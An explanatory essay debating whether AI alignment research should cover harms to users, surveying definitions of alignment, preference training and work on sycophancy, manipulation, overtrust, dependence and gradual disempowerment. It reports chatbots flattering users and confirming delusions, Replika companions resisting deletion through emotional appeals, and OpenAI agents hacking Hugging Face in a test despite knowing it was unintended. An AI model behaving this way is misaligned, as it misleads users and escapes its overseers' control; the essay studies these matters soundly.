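# Should AI alignment research cover manipulation, overtrust and other harms to users?

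## What alignment research studies and what human-facing harms are

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It grew out of a worry that future systems more capable than any person might pursue goals their makers never chose, and that people might be unable to correct those systems or shut them down. Chatbots have since become part of ordinary life, and some researchers now want the field to also cover the harms that AI systems do to their users. These human-facing harms affect a person's beliefs, choices, relationships or wellbeing, and they can occur while the system remains fully under its maker's control.

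Opinions divide over whether alignment research should cover effects like those found in an experiment on everyday advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that took either their side or the opposite side. Compared with the other group, people whose chatbot agreed with them were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again.

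How much worse off these people were is debatable. The researchers measured intentions at the end of the chat and did not follow the relationships afterwards. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They instructed the disagreeing chatbot to treat the person's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), so part of the gap may come from its criticism rather than the other chatbot's flattery.

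In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. In a very small share of them, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed and appeared to act on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some of these users lost money, and most continued to believe the theories. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down, those where people had adopted such false beliefs got more thumbs up than average, while those where people had come to regret sending a message that Claude wrote for them got fewer. Users seem to rate harmful conversations well when they have not noticed the harm.

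A chatbot can agree with a user who wants agreement, earn a good rating and leave the user worse off. Whether that is an alignment failure depends on the definition of alignment.

### Narrow and broad definitions

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) gave a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Because the definition concerns motives, an aligned system can still misread an instruction or miss a side effect, as a human assistant doing their best sometimes does. An assistant who buys apples because they think their employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Knowing the employer better would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Christiano thought a broader definition was defensible, but he preferred the narrow one because a broader one would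 include problems he considered much less urgent and expected to need quite different techniques.

Under this definition, whether the chatbot that takes its user's side in a quarrel is aligned depends on what it was trying to do. If it was trying to help and misjudged what would help, it was aligned but lacked knowledge about people, like the assistant with the apples. If it was trying to win approval, regardless of what the person wanted from the conversation, it was misaligned. The transcript could be the same in both cases. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and he warns against inferring the motive from the training objective. He points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it.

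"What the operator wants" is no easier to interpret. A person who describes a quarrel may want comfort and an honest opinion at once. The operator also need not be the user. In the experiment, the researchers had told the chatbot to flatter users, so it did what its operators wanted while misleading the user. A company that sets up a chatbot for its customers is in a similar position to the researchers.

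*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a broader usage, in which behaviour counts as misaligned because it harms individuals or society, regardless of motive. Under this definition, the agreeable chatbot was misaligned if it left its user worse off, even if it was trying to help and even if its operator had asked for flattery. A well-meaning chatbot can therefore be misaligned under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

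Großmann thinks it is a mistake to infer misalignment from harm, because an aligned system may do damage by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its conduct would have looked fine by the standards of the time, yet if the Transformer later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging by consequences would have to condemn the system in retrospect. He prefers the approach of negligence law, where courts judge an act by what someone could have known beforehand. This is a good objection to open-ended blame, but it applies less to flattery, because a developer who has read the experiments can set a standard in advance and test for it. For example, the standard could be that a chatbot should not assure people they are in the right when the account they give suggests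 otherwise.

Other definitions fall between these two. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, a standard based on the agent's behaviour rather than its motives. By this standard, the chatbot is aligned if the person came for comfort but not if they came for a second opinion.

The history of the term "AI alignment" does little to settle what it covers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace it to work from around 2016 on highly capable future systems. By 2022, InstructGPT's developers were applying it to language models whose answers were untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Christiano had himself once used "the alignment problem" for the wider task of building systems that share human values. Jha and colleagues now distinguish three main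 meanings according to what has to be aligned and with what. The last column below applies their scheme to the quarrel experiment, which they do not discuss.

| Meaning | What has to be aligned | With what | Does the flattering chatbot fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | Only if its developers did not want such agreement |
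| Social judiciousness | Systems in real use | A moral or social standard from outside | Yes, if the flattery feeds a harmful trend in society |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | No, unless the flattery is a sign of a dangerous goal |

### How training on human feedback works

Ratings matter here because developers train models on them. A developer starts with a language model trained on a large body of text, then adjusts it in three steps.

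The first step produces answers: the model writes two or more replies to the same prompt. In the second, people read the replies and mark the one they prefer. Nobody can rate every reply a model might give, so the developer trains another model, the preference model, to predict the choices. It assigns each reply a score *r*, and a common formula turns the scores of replies A and B into the probability that a rater prefers A:

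P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. In the third step, the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

No part of this procedure records what happens to a person after the rating. As Sharma and colleagues note, most collections of human preferences capture what people like in the short term, and such feedback can encourage a model to put agreement before accuracy. If raters respond as the people in the quarrel experiment did, flattering replies get higher scores in the second step and become more common in the third. (In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o over excessive flattery.)

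The strength of this pressure varies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into confirming a false belief or taking over a personal decision, and sampled 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of these replies. If the preference model had favoured harmful replies, their share of the selections would have risen as the sets grew, but it barely changed in either direction. The preference model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it did not favour harmful replies as users do in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it did not select against them either. Developers also train models on material generated from written principles, so human feedback is now one of several influences, though still a central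 one.

### The harms

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The Decoder reports an example from research by Cheng and colleagues in which someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their trash on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". The favourite human answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. Flattery can even contradict the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies, "You did what's right for you".

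*Manipulation* influences a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, whereas rational persuasion uses facts and arguments. Sharma and colleagues use the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot persuades this person if it sets out the jobs to be gained and the species at risk, but manipulates them if it presses on their worries until, without noticing, they rank economic need above the forest. Researchers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A chatbot can manipulate because a propagandist instructs it to, or because it may have learned to do so in training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation under malicious use, and puts risks to human autonomy in a different chapter, on risks to society as a whole.

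*Overtrust* means believing an AI system to be more reliable or better intentioned than it is. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, believed ChatGPT when it told him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. According to Toronto Life, he asked the chatbot whether he sounded delusional, and it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation lasted more than 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks was paranoid for about three weeks before a different chatbot helped him break free.

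*Overreliance*, the behaviour that overtrust leads to, is acting on a system's output when it is wrong. A common example is a lawyer filing a brief that cites court cases a chatbot made up. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, estimated that a single such case could easily cost $10,000. The survey groups misplaced trust, reliance and emotional dependence under one heading, but each can occur without the others. For example, a lawyer in a hurry may file a brief from a chatbot they do not trust. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies, telling some that a human wrote them and others that an AI did. People trusted the supposed AI less, yet its flattery shifted their judgement just as much. Warnings that only lower trust may therefore do little to protect people.

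*Emotional dependence* is reliance on an AI system for emotional support in a way that harms the person's wellbeing or other relationships. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study treated the chatbot as a spouse, said that nobody else understood them and grew distressed about message limits. Attachment alone does not meet the definition, and Sharma and colleagues treat it as a condition that makes harm more likely rather than as a harm in itself.

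Long before chatbots, overtrust was a subject in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers watched pilots and plant operators use automation. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation when one should not and "disuse" for neglecting it when it would help. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See described good trust as calibrated to what a system can do, with overtrust exceeding that level and distrust falling short of it. On this view, people should trust a machine as much as its abilities warrant, which sometimes means trusting it more. Chatbots complicate this because, unlike autopilots, they are trained to win people's approval.

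Some researchers would widen alignment research to cover harms to users. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, for example, propose "socioaffective alignment", their term for how well an AI system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with a user. Others would limit the field to what capable systems are trying to do and whether people can control them, and leave harms to users to other disciplines. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce the harm from sycophancy, so they suggest that regulators require audits for it before a model is released.

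## The case for widening alignment research

Researchers have given four reasons for alignment to cover harms to users: human judgement has weaknesses, relationships change what people want, obedient systems can do damage, and avoiding harm is too modest a goal.

### People are part of the system

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety on online forums, made the earliest of these arguments in two short posts in December 2018, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". He started from two known weaknesses of machine learning. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, does well on pictures like those it learned from but may fail on unfamiliar ones, a problem researchers call distributional shift. It can also be fooled by adversarial examples, pictures that someone has deliberately altered just enough to make it give a wrong answer. Dai saw no reason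 to think human values were free of similar faults.

As an example of an unfamiliar case, Dai described a computer game in which creatures that seem to have feelings evolve by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter if the player saves it first, or if identical copies are running elsewhere? Dai did not think people should trust their gut on such questions, because gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience.

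His argument has three premises: human values become unreliable in conditions far from those that shaped them, capable AI systems will bring about such conditions, and an aligned AI system is guided by the values people actually have. It follows that a system can be aligned with its users and still lead them badly astray, so researchers who want safe AI cannot assume that the people directing it are safe too.

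Some of this could happen by accident. AI systems might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, or offer them something like social media but far harder to resist. Even a sincere attempt to find out what someone most wants could go wrong if the system tries one option after another until the person responds strongly, which is in effect a search for that person's adversarial examples.

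Other people could also use AI to change someone's values on purpose, and Dai thought that attackers would have the advantage. A manipulator can easily check whether the target has adopted the new value, but a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, which is much harder to test for. Shutting out all outside influence would protect a person but also stop them from learning.

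Dai thought AI could be part of the remedy. A system might defer ultimately to the conclusions people would reach in a safe and familiar setting, and treat the wishes of real people as evidence about those conclusions. If real people's values then became corrupted, the system could fall back on those conclusions. It would also sometimes overrule its users, and Dai acknowledged that his concern is in tension with the usual aim of building AI that people can correct.

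The most direct objection is that human judgement is more robust than the comparison suggests. One researcher replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly and notice when a problem is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has also worked in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they were trained on. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other. But both can err in the same direction, and he doubted that the check would hold against a system trying hard to defeat it, since cults and conspiracy theories already do. Some evidence for his view comes from the Claude users who gave a thumbs up to conversations that had led them into false beliefs, although such conversations were rare.

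It is also unclear what standard corrupted values fail to meet. If a person's own values are the standard, those values can hardly fail to meet it. Dai answered that nobody can yet rule out that there are true values which people might fail to discover. But his argument does not depend on this, because most people already have views about how they would and would not like to change. Someone who hopes never to become indifferent to their children has a reason to avoid a technology that would make them so, whatever the truth about morality.

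Christiano, whose narrow definition of alignment leaves this problem out, accepted that it exists. He guessed in an exchange with Dai that work on it was about a tenth as valuable as work on the motives of AI systems, partly because he thought the main obstacle was that few people care how their own values change. Dai replied that about 20 people were then working full time on motives and, as far as he knew, nobody on corrupted values, when Christiano's estimate would justify two. Christiano found that roughly right, so they disagreed more about the word "alignment" than about whether somebody should do the work. Seven years later, the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page was still a stub listing seven posts, four of them by Dai.

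### Preferences form inside the relationship

Dai was thinking mainly of future systems and extreme conditions. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) find a similar weakness in everyday companionship with chatbots.

To align a system, a developer needs people to say what they want and to judge whether they got it. According to Kirk and colleagues, researchers have mostly kept the problem manageable by assuming that what people want is stable and independent of the system. This assumption fails once people form lasting attachments to AI systems, because an attachment can change both what a person wants and how they judge the system's answers. The system then influences the standard its user judges it by, so nobody can tell whether an AI companion is aligned without studying how it affects its user over time.

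People form such attachments easily. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Experiments in the 1990s found that people preferred computers that flattered them. Some social cues, such as jokes or greetings, seem to be enough to produce attachment, as long as the machine appears to speak for itself rather than pass on someone else's messages.

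An exchange begins to feel like a relationship when each side affects the other, the partner seems irreplaceable and past conversations carry over into new ones. A chatbot that remembers its user and carries out tasks for them has more of these qualities than one that starts afresh each time. Kirk and colleagues think it largely irrelevant whether the system feels anything in return, because it is the user's perception that changes their behaviour.

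They connect this to reward hacking, a familiar topic in AI safety, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more to clean up. In *social* reward hacking, a system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences or perceptions to meet a short-term objective, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term wellbeing. Sycophancy is one example. Another is the attempts by chatbots on the companion app Replika to talk users out of deleting it. Alignment researchers have long wanted AI systems not to resist shutdown, and these chatbots resist it by appealing to the user's feelings. A companion may not even need to argue, because some users have grieved when a company closed a service, and a person who expects to grieve will hesitate to switch a companion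 off.

Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas for alignment researchers, which they base on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and connection with others:

- *Present and future selves.* Should an AI companion give people what they want now, or challenge them when that would serve them better later? An assistant that does everything on request may leave its user less capable, so a designer might deliberately make some kinds of help less convenient.
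- *Self and system.* How can people make choices that are their own when the system advising them has helped to form their preferences?
- *AI and human relationships.* How much should the comfort of an AI companion count against its effect on other relationships? A companion can relieve loneliness, but someone used to a partner that never disagrees may become worse at compromising with people.

Good relationships change people too, which makes this argument hard to apply. A good running coach and a manipulative AI companion may both give someone new tastes and earn that person's high opinion. Kirk and colleagues concede that it is still hard to distinguish legitimate changes of preference from undue influence, and formal work on changing preferences has not solved the problem. Without that distinction, a developer who accepts their argument still does not know what to train a model to do.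 Kirk and colleagues also note that much of the research on how people interact with computers comes from single sessions, so the claim that months of companionship reshape a person's preferences is partly extrapolation. Some cases are clear enough to act on without a theory of autonomy, such as an app that begs its users to stay.

### Harm without a misaligned goal

A system can also hurt people while working just as its makers designed it to. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, count an AI system's effect on someone's emotions or emotional functioning as an "affective harm" if it does at least one of the following:

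- sets back their psychological wellbeing
- undermines their emotional autonomy
- impairs their ability to regulate their own emotions
- affects their ability to act in the world as themselves

A system is affectively unsafe if, in normal use, it harms people by reading their emotions, optimising for them or merely influencing them. An effect can count as a harm even if the person does not recognise it as one.

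The argument begins with emotions, which direct attention and help people work out what matters to them. A system that changes what someone feels therefore also changes what they notice and want. It can do this without a wrong goal or any output that a safety test would flag. For example, a video app may steer a teenager who has shown an interest in mental health towards more and more material about self-harm. The app is optimising for engagement, as its operator intended, and the harm comes from the accumulated material rather than any one recommendation. Ifländer and colleagues cite the case of Molly Russell, who died at 14 after long exposure to such material on Instagram. They conclude that research on goal-directed behaviour will miss this kind of harm, and that such harm needs its own safety frameworks.

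The harm they describe most fully is "self-alienation", in which a person's feelings gradually come to reflect the system's influence instead of their own history. It is hard to detect because people notice a loss through the same feelings that have changed. Someone who has stopped caring about old friends may not feel that anything is missing. The definition also covers damage to relationships, some of which affects people who never used the system, like the other party in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. It includes bias too, such as when models attribute sadness to women and more aggressive emotions to men in identical situations.

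An alignment researcher could answer that these systems did have the wrong goal. Ifländer and colleagues themselves trace much of the harm to training that rewards engagement and agreement over accuracy and long-term wellbeing, and poorly chosen objectives are a standard topic in the field. This answer works if alignment means alignment with users or with society, but not under Christiano's definition, by which a system that maximises viewing time for an operator who wants that is aligned, whatever happens to the viewer. The argument for widening the field is therefore strongest against the narrow definition of alignment. Against the broad one, it mostly shows that researchers have neglected something they already had reason to study.

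Another weakness in the definition of affective harm is that people's feelings also change from what they once were when they fall in love or complete a course of therapy. If people can suffer a harm without recognising it, somebody else has to decide which changes were for the worse. Ifländer and colleagues accept that what people report at the time is not enough to identify these harms, and say the field still lacks the measures needed to do so.

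#### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. Most accounts of loss of control imagine AI systems that do seize it.

The argument's first premise is that institutions look after people partly because they need them. Governments need citizens who work, and a culture that made its members unable to support themselves would not have lasted. The second premise is that AI will become a competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. Firms and states under pressure from rivals will then replace people, and institutions that no longer need people will slowly stop serving them. This could happen even if every AI system faithfully served the institution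 that ran it. The argument includes harms to users in its account of culture, where AI-generated material may exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, a critic finds the economic step unconvincing. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. Most of humanity might lose out, but a small group would stay in charge, so the danger would be the familiar one of concentrated power. Heads of government and of AI companies could ask trustworthy AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to prevent it. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite solved technical alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A gradual problem would also leave time to respond.

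One defender of the argument answers with a simple model of two rival teams of people and AI. The people on the first team ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people on the second team ask for the same, on condition that they remain in charge. The defender expects the first team to win but its people to lose control. How well the model fits the world depends on how fierce the competition is and how easily the rivals could agree to stop. The critic thinks agreement would be fairly easy, because only a few states and companies would have to take part and they would deal with each other repeatedly.

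*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a more hopeful view of culture, in which people exploited by AI products visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who use AI well. This could curb a compulsive habit that friends and family can see, but it seems less likely to curb flattery, since the flattering chatbot in the quarrel experiment got the better ratings. The same critic also describes a version of the scenario they find more plausible than they expected, in which companies sell subtly addictive AI that flatters its users into using it more, and people gradually lose interest in being told the truth.

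Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios hardly react. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process. Yet people respond to what they believe about a technology, much as a rumour of failure can cause a run on a sound bank. Fear of losing control could set off protest and regulation long before AI systems could replace everyone. Jedlička expects this conflict itself to be among the most serious disruptions, so he does not offer it as reassurance.

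Some people accept that gradual disempowerment is dangerous but dispute how serious it is. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls it "a problem, but not really an existential threat by itself", arguing that humanity's potential would technically survive even if one billionaire took over the earth and killed almost everyone who did not share his ideology. By that standard very little short of extinction would matter, so failing to meet it doesn't show that gradual disempowerment is unimportant.

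### Avoiding harm is too low a target

The arguments so far are all about harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from several universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that a field concerned only with harm is not ambitious enough.

Laukkonen and colleagues compare alignment research with psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on mental illness and became much better at measuring and treating it. But nobody can learn from a depression scale what a good life consists of. Around 2000, psychologists in a movement called positive psychology began to study wellbeing, purpose and strengths of character in their own right. Laukkonen and colleagues believe alignment has reached a similar point. Most of its methods, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, specify what a system must not do.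 They call this "negative alignment" and consider it necessary but incomplete.

The argument has two main premises. The first is that a model can meet every safety requirement and still serve people poorly, for instance by giving quick answers to someone who would have gained more from understanding the problem. The second is that developers who deal with harms one at a time will often act only after the damage has happened, and that this problem grows as AI systems are used in more varied settings. A model trained towards something good might avoid many of these harms without a separate rule for each. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want research on AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative.

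They would test models differently. A safety test on a divisive political topic might check that the model declines to answer, while a test of positive alignment would check that it presents the opposing views fairly. An ordinary test of an assistant checks whether the user finished the task. They would also check whether the user is now better able to do it alone, since an assistant can either help users grow or make them dependent on it. They compare this to medicine, where doctors are supposed to promote health as well as treat disease and follow their patients' wishes.

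People disagree about what a good life is, so a company that trains its models to promote one may end up imposing its own view. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this danger of paternalism, and grant that harm prevention has clearer success criteria on which people can broadly agree. They add that safety work also involves value judgements. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but a model may readily help run a factory farm more efficiently, which many people consider wrong.

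Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities decide what flourishing means to them. A person could authorise a system to hold them to their long-term goals, much as a client engages a lawyer for their judgement but keeps the final say. Someone else could choose a system that simply follows instructions. This protects people from having a company's ideals forced on them, but it relies on preferences that the other arguments for widening give reason to doubt. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer flattery to truth. Some users will choose a system that flatters them, and the developer must then either let them or overrule them for their own good. Asking people what they want before they become attached to a particular system might reduce this conflict but would not remove it.

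Laukkonen and colleagues cite studies in which positive psychology reduced patients' symptoms, and suggest that positive alignment could similarly reduce failures such as sycophancy. The studies were of people, so applying their results to language models is conjecture. Developers could test the idea by training otherwise identical models with and without positive alignment goals and comparing how often they flatter users.

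### Inside the field or beside it

These researchers agree that most alignment research has left out something important about people, but they disagree about whether the field should cover it.

Kirk and colleagues want alignment research to cover the influence of AI systems on their users. If a person's goals change under a system's influence, measuring that influence is part of assessing whether the system is aligned, and a study that ignores it measures alignment badly. They describe their agenda as a complement to existing work in psychology and safety engineering.

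Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), who study how people use computers, also keep the word "alignment" in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, but they apply it to people as well as AI. They propose "bidirectional" alignment, in which AI adapts to human values while people learn to question and correct AI systems and change along with them. A 2025 workshop on the idea received more than 100 submissions. But the idea is in tension with the worries of Kirk and colleagues, because "mutual adaptation" includes both learning to spot a chatbot's errors and learning to prefer its company to that of friends. Mutual adaptation cannot be a goal until someone specifies which kinds are welcome.

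Laukkonen and colleagues prefer to make positive alignment a distinct agenda within alignment research, with its own benchmarks and training data, while safety work continues alongside it. They need to show only that existing methods leave a worthwhile goal unpursued, whereas Kirk and colleagues need to show that those methods misjudge whether a system is aligned.

Ifländer and colleagues depart furthest from the existing field. They say Kirk and colleagues have done the most to address dependence and the loss of autonomy, but criticise them for remaining within alignment, which aims to optimise how a system behaves towards its user. Ifländer and colleagues would rather start by deciding which effects on people's emotions are impermissible. A regulator could then prohibit an effect without first settling what a model's goals are or whether it has any, though it would still need a way to detect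 the effect.

Dai cared more about the work than the label. He told Christiano that he would accept "alignment" for the narrow problem and "beneficial AI" for the broad one if everyone switched to those terms. He worried that until then, readers who learned that a researcher was optimistic about "alignment" might conclude that the whole problem of making AI go well was nearly solved, when the researcher was optimistic only about the AI's motives.

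## Two cases against widening alignment research

Two groups oppose widening the field. Some alignment researchers want to keep it narrow because they think loss of control is a more serious problem and too few people work on it. Critics of the technology industry think harms to users come from what companies choose to build and reward, so they doubt that alignment research of any kind is the remedy.

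### An irreversible risk and a small field

Christiano, who defines alignment narrowly, as concerning only what an AI system is trying to do, has said he works on it because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction. Shortly after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, he put the total risk at around 10–20%, which he called "high enough to obsess over".

Someone can still repair most harms to users. Allan Brooks recovered from his delusion, courts can award damages, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. If people could no longer correct or shut down AI systems, they would have no chance to learn from the mistake and try again. On this view, even a modest reduction in the risk of losing that control is worth more than a large reduction in harms that society can undo.

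Großmann reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in 2026, and that the independent evaluator METR called this a "misalignment incident". The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on, and one noted, "task impossible, peers doing it". People who want to keep alignment research narrow can cite this as a sign that their problem is urgent.

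Estimates of the size of the risk differ widely. People can also disagree about how much a permanent loss should outweigh harms that are happening now, which is a question of priorities rather than fact. Someone could accept Christiano's estimate and still think researchers owe something to people whom existing products are hurting. Those who would widen the field can also reply that some harms to users are permanent, as the death of Molly Russell was.

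Großmann has a different answer to the claim that alignment exists only to prevent catastrophes. The claim depends on researchers being able to identify catastrophic risks in advance, but in a complex society small changes can interact and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. This is a good reason not to ignore small harms, but it gives no reason to prioritize flattery or dependence over the many other small changes that might grow.

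Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, treat harms to users mainly as evidence about that danger. In *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a woman who had kept her schizophrenia under control until ChatGPT convinced her that the diagnosis was wrong and she should stop her medication. They call such harm tragic but add that this "isn't why we're highlighting this case".

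Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the fact that a chatbot can explain why it is wrong to encourage a delusion and then encourage one anyway, even while its developer tries to stop it. They compare it to a man who agrees that flattering a friend on the edge of psychosis is dangerous, but does so whenever the two of them talk. They argue that nobody should give such a man great power, however much good he does for other people. They expect companies to suppress most of these cases eventually with patches that leave the underlying problem in place. Someone who wants alignment to cover harms to users would consider fewer such cases a success in itself.

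The narrow group also worries about how few people work in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical safety work. Harms to users attract attention from far outside the field. In April 2025 a Reddit user described a partner's "Chatgpt induced psychosis" in a thread that drew more than 1,500 replies, and within four months Rolling Stone, The Guardian and The New York Times had reported on similar cases. Regulators and courts have also taken an interest, and companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that embarrass them.

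Some researchers add that charities that pay for safer chatbots may be helping to sell them. If donors paid to make driverless cars safer, more driverless cars would be on the roads. Safer chatbots could similarly bring in money for the more powerful systems these researchers fear.

The argument from scarcity assumes that people who study harms to users would otherwise study loss of control. Many of them are psychologists or interface researchers who probably would not. The field is also growing, and the same estimate for 2022 was only 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. Research that ranks low can still deserve some of the field's effort. By Christiano's guess of one-tenth, a field of 600 could spare 60 people for research on corrupted values, although he was judging a narrower subject than harms to today's users.

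Outside attention also reaches only the harms that somebody notices. The Claude users who gave a thumbs up to conversations that had led them into false beliefs had no complaint to take to a journalist or a court. How to rank the two problems depends on priorities, but whether widening the field would draw people away from work on loss of control is an empirical question that can't be answered by counting researchers.

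### What the word should cover

Those who want to keep "alignment" narrow argue that a word covering every bad effect of AI does not guide research. Christiano once said he did not think the broadest meaning, everything that helps AI go well, "really deserves a word". Großmann, who doubts that alignment can keep society safe under any definition, also objects to a loose one. He warns that inferring misalignment from harm makes it "a catch-all explanation for failure" that nobody can test, because researchers can describe almost any bad result as unintended after the event.

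*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, explains how the term "alignment" can mislead people now that it is applied to language models as well as future systems. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, would translate "apple" into French if a user listed a few fruits with their translations and left the last translation blank, but it did not follow instructions. Researchers began to use "alignment" for the practical problem of getting such models to do as people asked. When a company now says that its model is well aligned, it may mean only that the model seems to follow instructions, while the public takes this to mean that the model is safe to trust with power. Widening the term to include good conduct towards users could make this confusion worse, because a chatbot might be called aligned after a test shows that it doesn't flatter users, even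 though nobody knows how it would behave with more autonomy.

Christiano also worried that if companies present bland, overcautious chatbots as successes of alignment, people who find them irritating may come to think that alignment means "making AI systems inoffensive". In his reply, *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Stephen Casper agreed that this could happen but rejected the idea that work on existential risk is separate from work on today's systems.

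One good reply to the demand for a narrow meaning of "alignment" comes from a commenter on *The problem with the word alignment*, who points out that "ethics" covers the allocation of donated organs, the moral beliefs of different peoples and whether moral commands can be true. The word remains useful even though it barely narrows down what a particular ethicist works on.

Narrow terms can also distort research. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* distinguishes "aimability", the ability to point an AI system at a goal, from "goalcraft", the choice of goal. It argues that because the choice of goal has had no common name, researchers drift towards the easier problem of aiming, where they can "show a concrete improvement on a metric and publish a paper". Dai had made a similar complaint to Christiano, that dividing the problem into motives and competence puts protection against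 manipulation under competence, which suggests that it can wait.

Christiano conceded much of this. He said that it was bad to use a definition to settle research priorities, and that he should not have given lower urgency as a reason for preferring his own definition. He also included AI-assisted manipulation among the problems that a defensible definition of alignment could cover, and later began calling his narrow problem "intent alignment". This part of the dispute is largely about how to use the word "alignment", and a second term resolves most of it, but does not settle who should get funding.

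### Who should do the work

Psychologists already study how people become dependent, interface researchers study how people misjudge machines, and consumer lawyers deal with deceptive products. An alignment researcher who took up emotional dependence would be nearly a beginner in a subject that others know well.

Christiano favours a division of labour in which alignment research gives developers the ability to decide how a system behaves, customers choose among the results, and legislators decide what to restrict. He has opinions about whether chatbots should produce sexual content or comment on politics, but as an alignment researcher he does not consider himself "in the business of pushing for or against any of those decisions". (OpenAI drew a comparable line in 2025, when it removed persuasion from the severe risks that its safety framework tracks.)

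He also thinks that mixing the subjects leads people to misjudge research. His own group was looking for ways to detect when a model says what people would believe rather than what is true, or changes its behaviour because it no longer thinks anyone is testing it. Someone who thought this work was meant to prevent crashes in driverless cars would find many of its technical decisions bizarre. In the discussion that followed, Casper replied that any misaligned model behaves badly on some set of inputs, so a good tool for finding those inputs should also help with cars. Another participant objected that a lie detector is little use for a car that cannot drive any better.

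Whether alignment methods also work on harms to users is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the harm. A chatbot that encourages a delusion it can recognise as one seems to be doing something close to lying, so a method for catching models that tell people what they want to hear could serve both alignment research and user protection. Emotional dependence is harder to address this way because it can develop without the chatbot saying anything false, and psychologists' knowledge is probably more useful there.

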